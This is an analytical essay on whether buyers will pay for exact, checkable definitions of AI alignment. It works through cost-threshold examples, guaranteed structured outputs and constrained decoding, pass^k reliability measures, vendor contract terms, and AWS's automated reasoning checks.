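- A guaranteed design costs $30,000 a year and comes with a proof that limits what the agent can send and where. The chance of failure is 1% in each half-year, because the definition may not match the deployed system, as happened with Bluetooth pairing. The design also can't do 4% of the agent's tasks, which loses another $40,000.

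| Option | Yearly cost, with lost work | Expected failures per year | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | $0 | 0.20 | 0.20L |
| Patch | $10,000 | 0.12 | $10,000 + 0.12L |
| Guaranteed design | $70,000 | 0.02 | $70,000 + 0.02L |

The patch is worth buying when 0.08L exceeds $10,000, which means L is above $125,000. The guarantee is a better buy than the patch when 0.10L exceeds $60,000, which means L is above $600,000. A company whose loss is between $125,000 and $600,000 is right to buy the patch, even though the guaranteed design is much safer.

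The second threshold depends heavily on how long the patch lasts. If the patch worked all year, the company would expect 0.04 failures, and the guarantee would be worthwhile only if each failure cost more than $3 million. The thresholds also depend on how much work the guaranteed design loses. If it lost 1% of tasks instead of 4%, the original threshold would fall to $300,000.

Anderson gives a reason to expect that patching won't keep attackers out for long. He imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which turns up once in a billion hours of testing on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender with 10 million hours finds about 10,000, or 1% of the total, so there is only a 1% chance that these include the attacker's bug. (Anderson's own figures are 100,000 and 10%, which don't follow from his assumptions and overstate the defender's chances.)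 One way to avoid this problem is to make the security-critical part of the product small enough that the defender can find all its bugs. Anderson doubted that vendors would do this, because it would make applications harder to write, which is a loss of usefulness like the 4% of lost tasks.

If the company is instead unsure whether the guarantee is genuine, and sees an even chance that the product is no safer than an unprotected agent, it expects 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.11 failures a year. That is hardly better than with the patch, so the guarantee is worth buying only if L is above $6 million. Doubt about quality, the source of the lemons problem, has raised the threshold tenfold. A company facing a loss of $2 million would buy the patch, though it would be $140,000 a year better off with the guaranteed design if the guarantee were genuine. A definition that let the company check the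 claim could therefore be worth a lot of money.

### What a warranty can replace

A warranty might remove the buyer's doubt without anyone inspecting the design. Suppose L is $600,000 and the seller promises to pay it whenever the agent fails. A seller with the genuine design expects to pay out $12,000 a year, while a seller with an empty claim expects to pay $120,000. If the warranty adds $50,000 to the price, the first seller gains $38,000 by offering it and the second loses $70,000. The buyer can therefore infer which product is sound from who offers the warranty, provided both sellers know their own failure rates and could afford to pay.

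*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) analyzes warranties and makes a related argument about disclosure. If sellers can prove their quality at no cost, the best seller will do so. The next best must then follow, or buyers will assume it is no better than the other silent sellers, and eventually only the worst stay silent. Erlei and colleagues note that real sellers often disclose selectively or use complexity to hide bad results. For alignment, the argument fails at its first step, because a seller has nothing exact to prove without a definition.

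A warranty also needs part of a definition, since buyer and seller must agree on what counts as a failure. They can easily agree that a payment to the wrong account is one, but it's harder to agree on when an answer wasn't what the user intended. The warranty doesn't need a proof, and it needs a threat model only if the seller wants to exclude some attacks. A buyer who receives full compensation has little reason to ask how the design works. The seller, or an insurer that prices the risk, has to ask instead.

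### Losses that fall on other people

Suppose that half of L falls on outsiders, such as the suppliers whose bank details the agent leaks. The company counts only its own half, so it prefers the guarantee to the patch only when 0.10 × L/2 exceeds $60,000, which means L must exceed $1.2 million. When L is between $600,000 and $1.2 million, the guarantee would save money overall, but the company would still choose the patch.

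If L is $900,000, the company's expected cost is $64,000 with the patch and $79,000 with the guarantee. Including everyone's losses, the expected cost is $118,000 with the patch and $88,000 with the guarantee. Choosing the patch saves the company $15,000 but adds $45,000 to other people's expected losses. A warranty that covers only the buyer's loss would not change this.

The imbalance can be far greater. Anderson reports the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect themselves, but hardly $1 to stop attackers from using their computers against Amazon or Microsoft. *Information Security Economics* describes Camp and Wolfram's proposal to treat such insecurity like air pollution, with tradable credits for vulnerabilities.

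Making a company bear the losses from failures can change what protection it buys. Anderson reports that when a customer in the United States disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and the banks grew careless. American banks suffered much less fraud although they spent less on security. These countries surely differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that demand for protection depends on who bears the losses as well as on their size.

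### Who pays for writing the definition

This assumes that somebody has already worked out what the guarantee should promise. Once a definition is published, every competitor can use it for free. If it costs D to develop and is worth B to each of n vendors, the industry gains whenever nB exceeds D, but no vendor will pay for it alone unless B exceeds D. Each would rather wait for another to develop it, which economists call the free-rider problem. Akerlof describes a similar problem when buyers judge all sellers by the group's average quality, because most of the return on good quality then goes to the group. A vendor could keep its definition secret, but customers would then have less reason to trust its claim, because no outsider could examine the definition.

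Customers may therefore badly want a definition that no vendor pays for. Universities and governments can fund the work because they don't need to recover its value through sales. A consortium can also split the cost, so each of its n members pays only D/n. TLS 1.3 came out of such an arrangement, which involved an open standards group and academic analysts. A definition's academic origin is thus poor evidence that the market didn't want it. Whether vendors adopted the definition and whether customers paid more for products that met it are better indicators of demand.

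The free-rider problem explains less when there are only a few large vendors. Anderson argues that information technology tends toward markets with dominant firms, and a few researchers' time is a small expense for a leading AI company. If such companies don't write definitions of alignment, the more likely explanations are that B is small or that the definitions are very hard to find. Rivals also can't reuse a proof that one product meets a definition, so a vendor whose customers cared should be willing to fund the proof itself.

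### Observations that would count against each prediction

The best case that deployment will create demand rests on the $600,000 threshold. As companies give agents more authority, L rises, and attackers have more reason to look for ways around each patch. Both changes push buyers toward guaranteed designs, whose vendors then need a checkable statement to distinguish their guarantees from empty claims. Customers who bear the largest losses themselves should switch first. It would count against this prediction if these customers renewed patched products after repeated, costly failures, even though a design with a checkable guarantee was on sale and could do nearly everything they needed.

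The opposing argument is that buyers cannot see alignment, so they pay for what they can compare. A score or a warranty may satisfy them about their own losses, and much of the remaining harm falls on others. Vendors also have reason to hurry. Anderson calls the policy "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational where the first product to attract many users can lock them in. Exact definitions would then reach products mainly for interface properties or where a law required them. This prediction would be weakened if customers, with no law compelling them, made their contracts depend on an exactly stated alignment property and chose that product over a cheaper rival with equal scores. If they paid nothing extra for the definition, it might not have affected their choice.

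## A product case: guaranteed structured outputs

AI vendors already sell at least one exact guarantee about the format of a model's output, and they introduced it because customers asked for it. Developers often pass a model's output to other software, for instance to fill a database or operate a tool. The software usually requires JSON, a text format in which each value has a named field, such as `{"patient": 4471, "dose_mg": 5}`. If the model leaves out a bracket or puts a polite sentence before the record, the receiving program stops with an error. Developers can specify the format they need in JSON Schema, a language for listing which fields a record must have and what type of value belongs in each.

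For a long time, OpenAI's customers could not count on a model to follow a schema they put in the prompt. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), developers worked around the problem with open-source tools, careful prompts and repeated requests. The company had offered a "JSON mode" since 2023, but it did not guarantee that the output would match a particular schema. The programmer Simon Willison recalls in his blog post *OpenAI: Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* that the mode usually worked, but that something could always go wrong.

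In August 2024 OpenAI released Structured Outputs, a feature that guaranteed that a model's output would match a developer's schema. *Introducing Structured Outputs*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, described the feature as "one of our most highly requested". SiliconANGLE (2024), a technology news site, reported that chief executive Sam Altman attributed the release to "popular demand". Companies tend to say such things at launches, so the time and money developers were already spending on retries is better evidence of demand.

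In OpenAI's own test of complex schemas, a GPT-4 model from June 2023 matched the schema less than 40% of the time. A new model that OpenAI had trained to understand schemas reached 93%, and adding constrained decoding raised that to 100%. OpenAI judged 93% too low for robust applications. If failures are independent, a workflow that makes ten calls at that rate finishes without an error 48% of the time.

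### How constrained decoding works

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and ordinary software draws one of them. Constrained decoding changes the probabilities before the draw:

1. Before the model starts, the software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that fixes exactly which texts are allowed. Call the set of allowed texts L.
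2. At each step, the software works out which tokens would keep the text a valid prefix, meaning the beginning of at least one text in L. OpenAI gives the example of a schema with a single field named "value". An opening brace is valid at the start, but not after `{"val`.
3. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero, which engineers call masking.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, and draws the next token.
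5. It permits the token that ends the output only when the text so far is itself in L.

The guarantee is a theorem. If generation ends normally, the output belongs to L, because the ending token is available only after a text in L. Step 2 also ensures that the model can always extend an unfinished output to a text in L, provided its vocabulary can spell every text in L.

This theorem specifies all four parts of a precise definition. The system is the model together with the mask, and an attacker may write the whole prompt. A failure is a finished output outside L, and its probability is zero. Unlike the proofs for message authentication codes, the theorem needs no assumption about the attacker's computing power. It also holds for any model, even one with random weights. A prompt injection therefore can't break the format, though it can change what the model writes in the fields.

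### A valid record with the wrong dose

Suppose a doctor's note prescribes 2.5 mg of a drug, and a hospital wants the dose as a JSON record. The developer has carelessly chosen a grammar that allows only whole numbers, written in digits. The model has produced `{"dose_mg":2` so far. Without a mask, its probabilities for the next token (invented for this example) would be:

| Next token | Model's probability | After masking |
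|---|---|---|
| `.` | 0.90 | 0 |
| `}` | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| `5` | 0.04 | 0.40 |

The decimal point can't lead to any allowed text, so the software masks it and divides the other two probabilities by 0.10. With probability 0.6, the record ends there and is valid but gives an incorrect dose of 2 mg. With probability 0.4, the model writes a 5, and if it then closes the record, the result is `{"dose_mg":25}`, which is also valid but gives a tenfold overdose.

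A better schema would allow decimals, and the model would then probably write 2.5. But 25 would still be valid, so a model that misread the note could output the overdose without violating the guarantee.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) measured how often this kind of error occurs. It gave 21 models passages of text, a question and a schema, and compared each field of the answer with a checked reference. GPT-5.4 matched the schema on 99.97% of the text records but got every field right on fewer than half. The best model filled in 83.0% of the fields correctly, but on meeting transcripts the best result was 23.7%. In one case, participants had discussed customers aged 15 to 35, and a model entered "25 to 35".

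These figures probably understate what the models could do. Singh and colleagues turned off extended reasoning where they could, counted "United States" as wrong when the reference was "American", and marked correct lists wrong if the order differed. They also work for a company whose own model is in the comparison. But an automated format check would accept "25 to 35" regardless of how the researchers scored it.

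Singh and colleagues also tested three models on the meeting transcripts with the vendors' own schema enforcement switched on. The share of correct fields changed little, by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. The share of responses that matched the schema rose for two Gemini models, to 95.6% and 86.9%, but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4. Responses were capped at 2,048 tokens, so some may have been cut off. The theorem covers only outputs that end normally, which evidently excludes many when the records are long.

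### What the vendors exclude

At launch, OpenAI said the output might not match the schema if the model refused an unsafe request, reached the response's length limit, or called several tools in parallel. The feature also accepted only a subset of JSON Schema. OpenAI warned that the values in the output could still be wrong even when it matched the schema.

Other vendors now make similar offers. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) announced expanded support for JSON Schema and used the word "guarantee". Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* announced a public beta for two of its 2025 models and quoted a customer, OpenRouter, as saying the feature would "close a real gap for developers". Anthropic has since made the feature generally available. AWS's *Get validated JSON results from models* describes the same service for Anthropic's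 models and for open-weight models. Anthropic's and AWS's guarantees can cover the form of a model's tool calls as well as its answers.

Anthropic's 2026 documentation, *Structured outputs*, includes "Always valid" in its feature list but later limits the guarantee to "most cases". Refusals take precedence over the schema, and a response that reaches its length limit may be incomplete. Anthropic doesn't support schemas that refer to themselves, although OpenAI did at launch. It also doesn't support limits on the size of a number, so a hospital couldn't include a maximum dose in the guaranteed schema and would have to check it afterwards with its own software. Google's *Structured outputs* lists minimum and maximum values as supported.

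Anthropic also limits schema complexity. A request can include at most 24 optional fields, because each one roughly doubles part of the grammar, and schema conversion times out after 180 seconds. Google warns only that it may reject very large or deeply nested schemas. A developer complained on Google's forum, in *Please document allowed schema complexity*, that this was too vague and forced customers to find the limit by trial and error. This is a small example of a customer asking a vendor to state more exactly what a guarantee covers.

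Most of these exceptions come with a signal, such as an error message or a code for why the output stopped, so a customer's software can handle them. One of Anthropic's exceptions has no such signal and occurs when a field must contain one of a fixed list of values. The model may return a value with different capitalization, such as "Conversation Topic 3" where the list has "Conversation topic 3". The response ends normally, with no error, even though the text is outside L, so the product departs from the theorem in this case. Anthropic discloses the problem and advises developers to ignore capitalization when they compare values.

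### From the schema to the grammar

The theorem is about the grammar that the software builds from the schema, but the customer cares about the schema itself. If the conversion is wrong, a model can produce text that the grammar allows and the schema forbids. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected 9,558 schemas, most from real software, and tested the conversion on 8,950 of them, leaving out two sets they judged too easy or too hard. They distinguish three kinds of coverage. An engine has declared coverage of a schema if it accepts the schema without an error, and empirical coverage if its output in the experiment then matches the schema. It has true coverage if its grammar allows exactly the texts that the schema allows. Testing cannot establish true coverage for most schemas, because they allow infinitely many texts.

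The results for schemas with 100 to 500 fields, which Geng and colleagues took from public code on GitHub, were:

| Engine | Schemas accepted | Valid output, share of all schemas | Valid output, share of accepted schemas |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9% | 9% | 100% |
| Guidance | 60% | 41% | 69% |
| Llama.cpp | 61% | 39% | 63% |
| XGrammar | 69% | 28% | 41% |
| Outlines | 47% | 3% | 6% |
| No constraint | 100% | 13% | 13% |

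OpenAI's row isn't directly comparable with the others, because the other engines ran a small Llama model. Many of Outlines' failures were timeouts at the 40-second limit. The project behind Guidance also hosts the benchmark, so its good results deserve some caution. Still, OpenAI had clearly chosen to reject most difficult schemas and guarantee valid output for the rest. It accepted 89% of a set of simpler schemas for tool calls, and again every output was valid. Geng and colleagues interpret this as a conservative strategy by the commercial vendors. The figures date from January 2025, before Google expanded its support and Anthropic entered the market.

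Geng and colleagues also ran four open-source engines on the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories, each covering a feature of the language. XGrammar allowed at least one text that the schema forbids in 38 categories, and Guidance did so in one. The Bluetooth proof failed for a similar reason, because it described an object slightly different from the one in the device. With structured outputs, though, customers can protect themselves by checking each output with a free validation program, because the schema is precise.

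### What masking does to the answer

Masking can also change which valid answer the model gives. Suppose a company allows its support model only two answers, "refund approved" and "no refund". Without masking, the model would start with "refund" 90% of the time, and 99% of those answers would continue with "refused". It would write "no refund" the other 10% of the time, so it would deny the refund in 99.1% of cases. (These figures are also invented.) With masking, the model still starts with "refund" 90% of the time, because "refund" is a valid first word. But the software then blocks "refused" and leaves only "approved", so the company approves 90% of refund requests.

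If P(w) is the model's probability of writing the text w, the natural target is the model's distribution restricted to valid texts:

P(w given that w is valid) = P(w) / (sum of P over all texts in L)

In the refund example, the model would write "refund approved" with probability 0.009 and "no refund" with probability 0.1. The correct share of approvals is therefore 0.009/0.109, or about 8%. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) credits Park and colleagues with showing that masking doesn't sample from this distribution. Park and colleagues' correction, grammar-aligned decoding, multiplies each token's probability by the chance that an unconstrained continuation would be valid. That chance is 0.01 for "refund" and 1 for "no", which gives the correct share of about 8%.

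Calculating that chance for a real model is usually impractical. A simple alternative is to generate complete outputs without a mask and discard the invalid ones, but when Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues tried this on test files for a database program, only 2 of 500 outputs were valid. Their own method starts with a masked output, cuts it at a random point and generates a new ending under the mask. It then keeps either the new version or the old one, using a rule based on each version's probability under the model. Every version is valid, and with enough repetitions the outputs approach the correct distribution. *TreeCoder* (2025) compares this method with two other corrections that also approach the correct distribution but need different amounts of time and memory.

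The distortion should be small when the model would nearly always have followed the format anyway. That is a reason to train models on schemas, as OpenAI did, and to describe the required format in the prompt, as Anthropic does automatically. But the correct distribution is an exact property separate from validity, and customers had much less reason to ask for it, because a skewed choice between two valid answers doesn't cause an error.

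A related dispute is about how strict formats affect reasoning. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), by Zhi Rui Tam and colleagues, reported that they can make models worse at reasoning tasks but can help them choose from a list of categories. Having the model answer in ordinary language first and then converting the answer avoided most of the loss. Will Kurt replied on the blog of .txt, a company that works on constrained decoding. According to Geng and colleagues, he blamed poor prompts, missing context and badly designed schemas.

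Geng and colleagues then ran three reasoning tasks with Kurt's prompts on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Accuracy on school mathematics problems was 80.1% without constraints and between 81.6% and 83.8% with them. On the other two tasks, accuracy rose by up to about 3 points and never fell. Their schema put a reasoning field before the answer field, so the model could work through the problem within the format. Both sides may be right, since a format can lower accuracy if it leaves no room for reasoning.

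Tokens also don't line up neatly with the symbols of a grammar. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) reports that this mismatch can significantly reduce accuracy, and proposes a method that interferes as little as possible. Anthropic now applies the grammar only to the model's final output, not to the reasoning before it.

### Why a guarantee was possible here

Customers got the exact output property they wanted, but nobody had to define it for them, because JSON Schema already existed for ordinary software. Open-source developers had also enforced schemas on models with public weights before OpenAI did so on its own models, and OpenAI acknowledged five of their libraries. As with TLS, commerce brought existing work into major products, but this time it happened much faster and without a series of attacks to force the change. There is no sign that customers paid extra. OpenAI launched the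 feature with a model whose input price was half that of the previous version.

Because a specification already existed, no vendor had to pay to write a definition that its rivals could copy, which removed the free-rider problem. The specification also left customers to define what counts as a failure. Villa and colleagues could not define φ, the test that an AI system's result has to pass, for a general-purpose assistant, but a developer who writes a schema defines it for one application, in a language that a computer can check.

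Failures were also visible immediately, because a program that can't read a record reports an error. Customers could therefore count failures, compare vendors and complain. A false value inside a valid record causes no such error, and vendors only advise customers to check for it. Google, for example, tells developers to prepare for outputs that are "schema-compliant but semantically incorrect".

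Enforcement added little delay because it happens outside the model. OpenAI said that a typical new schema delayed the first request by less than 10 seconds, and later requests hardly at all. In tests by Geng and colleagues on schemas for tool calls, the model took about 15 milliseconds per token without constraints. Two engines roughly doubled that time, but the Guidance engine cut it to about 6 milliseconds by skipping ahead when the grammar allowed only one continuation. A customer with a supported schema therefore lost very little work in exchange for the guarantee, whereas the hypothetical agent in the earlier comparison lost 4% of its tasks.

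Finally, nobody had to define what the user intended in order to guarantee structured outputs. Honesty has no existing specification that software can check, its failures are often invisible, and a mask can't enforce it because whether a sentence is true can depend on the conversation. A mask can restrict some of an agent's actions. For example, a schema for an email tool can limit which recipients are permitted, but the agent can still send one of them something the user wanted to keep private.

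## What enterprise buyers say they need: surveys, interviews and contracts

Developers asked for valid JSON because a bad record stopped their programs. Companies that run agents complain more broadly that the agents are unreliable. They can raise this in a survey, where they give up nothing by asking for better, or in a contract negotiation, where the vendor has to accept or refuse their terms.

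### What teams running agents report

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners online between April and November 2025. They analysed the 86 of 306 survey responses that concerned systems in production or in a pilot. The respondents build agents, usually on someone else's model. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 17 used closed models such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's o3, so most respondents are probably customers of the AI companies. However, they are engineers, and other people may sign the contracts.

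Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability is the top difficulty, based on the 38% of practitioners who ranked "core technical performance" first, a category that also includes robustness and scalability. Another 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. Following a 1990 engineering standard, they define reliability as the probability of operating without failure for a specified period in a specified environment. This definition gives teams a quantity to measure, but each team still has to say what counts as a failure.

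In practice the teams limit what the agent can do, and the limits described here are all interface properties. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams fix the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, one agent that prepares insurance approvals for clinicians always looks up the coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that order, and decides only how to do each task. Other teams give the agent read-only access, or the same permissions as the employee using it.

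For everything else the teams rely mainly on people. Human checking was the most common way to evaluate an agent, at 74%, though only 31 respondents answered that question. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark for their system and used customer feedback or side-by-side trials instead. This is weak evidence against the idea that buyers are content with benchmark scores, but it isn't evidence that they want definitions. The teams had trouble making benchmarks because the data were confidential or every client's setup was different. The insurance team learns of some mistakes only when a payment is lost or a patient's approval is delayed, which makes its agent what economists call a credence good.

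Teams can tell a researcher that reliability matters without giving anything up, and wanting reliability is different from wanting a definition of it. The step limits are better evidence because an agent that stops for approval every few steps does less work, and Pan and colleagues found that teams deliberately accepted this in exchange for supervision. The sample leans toward people who attend events at the University of California, Berkeley, or know the researchers, and Amazon, Google and IBM helped fund the study. Pan and colleagues advise against reading the percentages as fixed rates for the industry.

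VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked 100 technical decision-makers whether their organizations had bought and installed dedicated tools for filtering prompts and detecting abuse. 34.7% said yes, and the rest said no or couldn't confirm it. Purchases are better evidence of demand than stated wishes, but the poll is small, and a filter is a substitute for a guarantee. The same article quotes OpenAI's explanation that "the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic security guarantees challenging". A company that wanted such a guarantee for OpenAI's browser agent could not have bought one, so low spending on filters doesn't show that customers would turn down a guarantee.

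### Success once and success every time

Researchers have made the complaint about reliability more exact. *τ-bench* (2024) tests agents on simulated customer service for an airline and an online shop. As *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the tasks, each has a customer with a history and a goal, such as an earlier flight, and a set of policy rules that the agent must follow. The benchmark introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of the k attempts succeeds. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, then

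pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k

If an agent succeeds on 90% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds (pass@8) is 99.999999%, and the chance that all eight succeed (pass^8) is 43%. Pass@8 suits a programmer who can run tests on eight drafts and keep the one that works, while pass^8 suits an airline, because every customer gets one attempt.

To estimate pass^k, researchers run a task n times, count the c successes, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With 8 successes in 10 runs and k = 3, 56 of the 120 possible groups contain only successes, so the estimate is 47%.

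Two results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, show how far the measures can diverge. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports one on τ-bench's shop tasks, and *CORE-Bench* (2024), which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, reports the other. Newer models should do better, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

| Test | One attempt | All k attempts | All k attempts, if every task were equally hard |
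|---|---|---|---|
| Shop tasks, k = 8 | 61% | 25% | 2% |
| Research tasks, k = 3 | 22% | 9% | 1% |

The agents were much more consistent than you would expect from the last column, so their failures must have been concentrated in certain tasks. An agent that always succeeded on a quarter of the shop tasks and about half the time on the rest would produce nearly the same figures as GPT-4o, though other mixtures would too. A customer that can find out which tasks the agent reliably completes can give it those and keep the others for its staff.

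*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts these tests to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^k by the average success rate to measure consistency separately from ability. The ratio is about 0.4 in both rows of the table. But an agent that can do only one task in ten, and does that one every time, gets a perfect 1. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that an average can also hide changes that matter to a particular customer. If a new model is reliable on five more tasks but no longer reliable on five others, pass^k may not change, but a company whose work consists of the second five can no longer rely on its agent. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running beside the new ones because upgrades could break its workflows.

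According to *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025), companies that answer to auditors need agents whose behaviour is repeatable and explainable. But an agent can be repeatable and still be wrong, as when a support agent wrongly refuses every refund. Pass^k would expose this failure only if someone had first recorded whether the refund was due in each test case. The measure specifies one part of a precise definition, but the benchmark's author still has to define what counts as failure, and most of the interviewed teams had no benchmark.

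Pass^k is also a poor measure of rare failures. An agent that fails once in 1,000 attempts has a pass^8 of 99.2%, but a company with 10,000 requests a day would still see about ten failures daily. The company would need about 3,000 consecutive successful attempts to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Even then, the result would apply only to customers like the simulated ones, who don't try to steal anything.

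### What the vendors promise

Contracts are stronger evidence than surveys because whoever breaks the promise has to pay. In a May 2025 version of its standard services agreement, OpenAI warrants that its services will "conform in all material respects with the Documentation". Otherwise, OpenAI provides the services as is and doesn't promise to correct defects or that output will be accurate. A copy of OpenAI's business terms on ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, has the same disclaimer.

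On a plain reading, OpenAI's warranty about documentation covers any property that OpenAI documents exactly. A customer who received records that broke a supported schema, outside the listed exceptions, would seem to have a claim. Anthropic also sells schema-matching output, but its *Commercial Terms of Service* contain no similar warranty. Anthropic warrants only that it is authorized to make the agreement and that doing so breaks none of its corporate rules.

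Both companies leave customers to judge whether the model has behaved well. Anthropic's customers must decide where human review is appropriate, and must warn their own users to check factual claims independently. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make customers responsible for what agents do and share on their behalf, and require them to provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". That phrase is about as vague as "what the user intends", but the contract can work without a definition because the buyer is responsible for oversight.

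OpenAI and Anthropic each generally limit their liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, though OpenAI makes an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. If a company pays $40,000 a year for a model and its agent sends $600,000 to the wrong account, the company could recover at most $40,000 under the cap, and only if it showed that the vendor had broken some obligation. Neither vendor's standard terms include a warranty covering the full loss, though such a warranty could signal that a product is sound. For trial features, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* lower the limit to $1,000 or the year's fees, whichever is less.

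Vendors make much more exact promises about uptime and speed. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* offers 99.9% uptime on every listed model, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also commits to more than 80 tokens per second, 99% of the time. An earlier version of the page, *Priority Processing for API Customers*, restricts the uptime commitment to enterprise customers and bases the speed figure on the median request in each five-minute period. Customers pay a premium for this mode, so some do pay for exact commitments when the property is easy to measure. Vendors can still weaken or drop these commitments. OpenAI lists no speed commitment for its GPT-6 models. Anthropic once offered a priority tier with a 99.9% uptime target, but according to its *Service tiers*, the target is now 99.5% and the tier is no longer on sale. Ordinary customers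 get "best-effort availability".

In its service-level agreement for online services, Microsoft (2025) defines a successful operation by the code the server returns, such as one in the 200s. If a model invents a patient's dose and the server returns 200, the operation still counts as successful. When Microsoft misses a service level, the customer may get a credit against its monthly fees. Redress Compliance, a consultancy that sells help with negotiating such contracts, puts the credit for OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud at 10% once monthly uptime falls below 99.9%. It says the agreement doesn't cover a decline in the model's quality, and advises customers to stay on a fixed model version and test before any upgrade.

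OpenAI's *API Scale Tier* lets enterprise customers buy capacity on one specific snapshot of a model. A fixed snapshot is probably the nearest thing to a behavioural guarantee in these offers. The customer's old test results stay relevant because the model hasn't changed, though OpenAI hasn't promised that the model performs well.

Vendors sometimes make commitments that involve judgement. An appendix to Microsoft's agreement includes a service-level commitment on virus detection, spam filtering and false positives. Whether an email is spam is partly a matter of opinion, but the two sides could still agree on how to count mistakes. The AI vendors' published terms contain no comparable commitment on honesty or on staying within the user's authority, though large customers may have private agreements that go further.

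### The promise about copyright

Buyers have obtained one substantial promise about output: protection against copyright claims. Mollod reports in *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* that Anthropic changed its terms in December 2023 to protect business customers against such claims over their authorized use of its services. OpenAI offers a similar indemnity for output. Its services agreement exempts this indemnity from the liability cap, and OpenAI cannot materially weaken it without the customer's consent. The protection is part of the standard terms, so a small company gets it without negotiating. Mollod's title suggests that Anthropic was catching up with rivals. If so, competition is at least as likely a cause as hard bargaining by any one customer.

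A vendor can indemnify customers against copyright claims without defining good behaviour because the law defines infringement and courts decide whether it occurred. The vendor can also exclude the riskiest cases. OpenAI's indemnity doesn't apply if customers should have known that the output was infringing, or if they switched off its filters. Nobody has comparable authority to decide whether an answer was honest, so an indemnity for dishonest answers would need its own definition of honesty.

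Customers have also obtained promises about their data. By default, neither company trains its models on business customers' content, and some customers have negotiated for Anthropic to retain none of it. These promises concern the vendor's own conduct, which it controls. Even so, Anthropic now reserves the right to keep and review data from models it designates as "Covered Models" for its own safety checks, regardless of what it had agreed about retention.

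### Selling proofs about company policy

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a product that comes closer to a definition of correct behaviour. Automated Reasoning checks compare a model's answers with a customer's own rules, for example on employee benefits or mortgage approvals. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains the process. Take a school whose policy is that students may submit homework late if they have a doctor's note:

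1. The school uploads its policy. A language model extracts variables, such as `hasDoctorsNote` and `maySubmitLate`, and the rules that connect them. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains that the rules use part of SMT-LIB, a standard format for logic. This one would be `(=> hasDoctorsNote maySubmitLate)`, meaning that if the first is true, so is the second.
2. AWS produces a report that scores how faithfully the rules represent the document and links each rule to its source. The school reviews the rules and tries them on sample questions.
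3. When the school's assistant answers a student, a language model translates the exchange into the same variables. "You have a doctor's note, so you can submit late" becomes the premise `hasDoctorsNote = true` and the claim `maySubmitLate = true`.
4. A logic engine checks whether the rules and the premise could hold while the claim is false. They can't, so the claim is proved and the result is VALID. If the claim contradicts the rules, the result is INVALID.
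5. The school's own software decides what to do with the result, because the checks report problems and don't block answers.

Step 4 is a proof, but steps 1 and 3 depend on language models and can go wrong. In an example from AWS, the statement "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" may come back VALID if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake. The proof is then correct for a formula that leaves out the word "fake". AWS also warns that the checks don't protect against prompt injection, since they test whatever text they receive.

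AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" and, in the same sentence, "provable assurance". A proof is either valid or not, so the percentage must describe the whole process, including the translation of answers into logic. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* later limits the claim to "unambiguous translations". If 10% of a customer's answers translate ambiguously, the 99% figure applies only to the other 90%.

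The wording also leaves unclear which errors the 99% figure counts. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 clearly translated answers are correct, and the checks approve 891 of those 900, or 99%. If the checks also approve 5 of the 100 wrong answers, about 0.6% of all approved answers are wrong. If they approve 50 of the wrong answers, about 5% are. A bank would care a great deal about this difference, but both cases fit "99% accuracy at detecting correct responses".

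A company policy is written in ordinary English, unlike a JSON schema, so a person has to compare it with the formal rules derived from it. CloudThat's *Amazon Bedrock Introduces Automated Reasoning* describes a workplace policy that became 71 rules and 80 variables. AWS reports that customers found repeatedly tuning such rules the biggest source of friction, so evidently even customers who wanted formal checks disliked writing the definitions. AWS now offers a tool that diagnoses failed tests and proposes new rules for the customer to approve.

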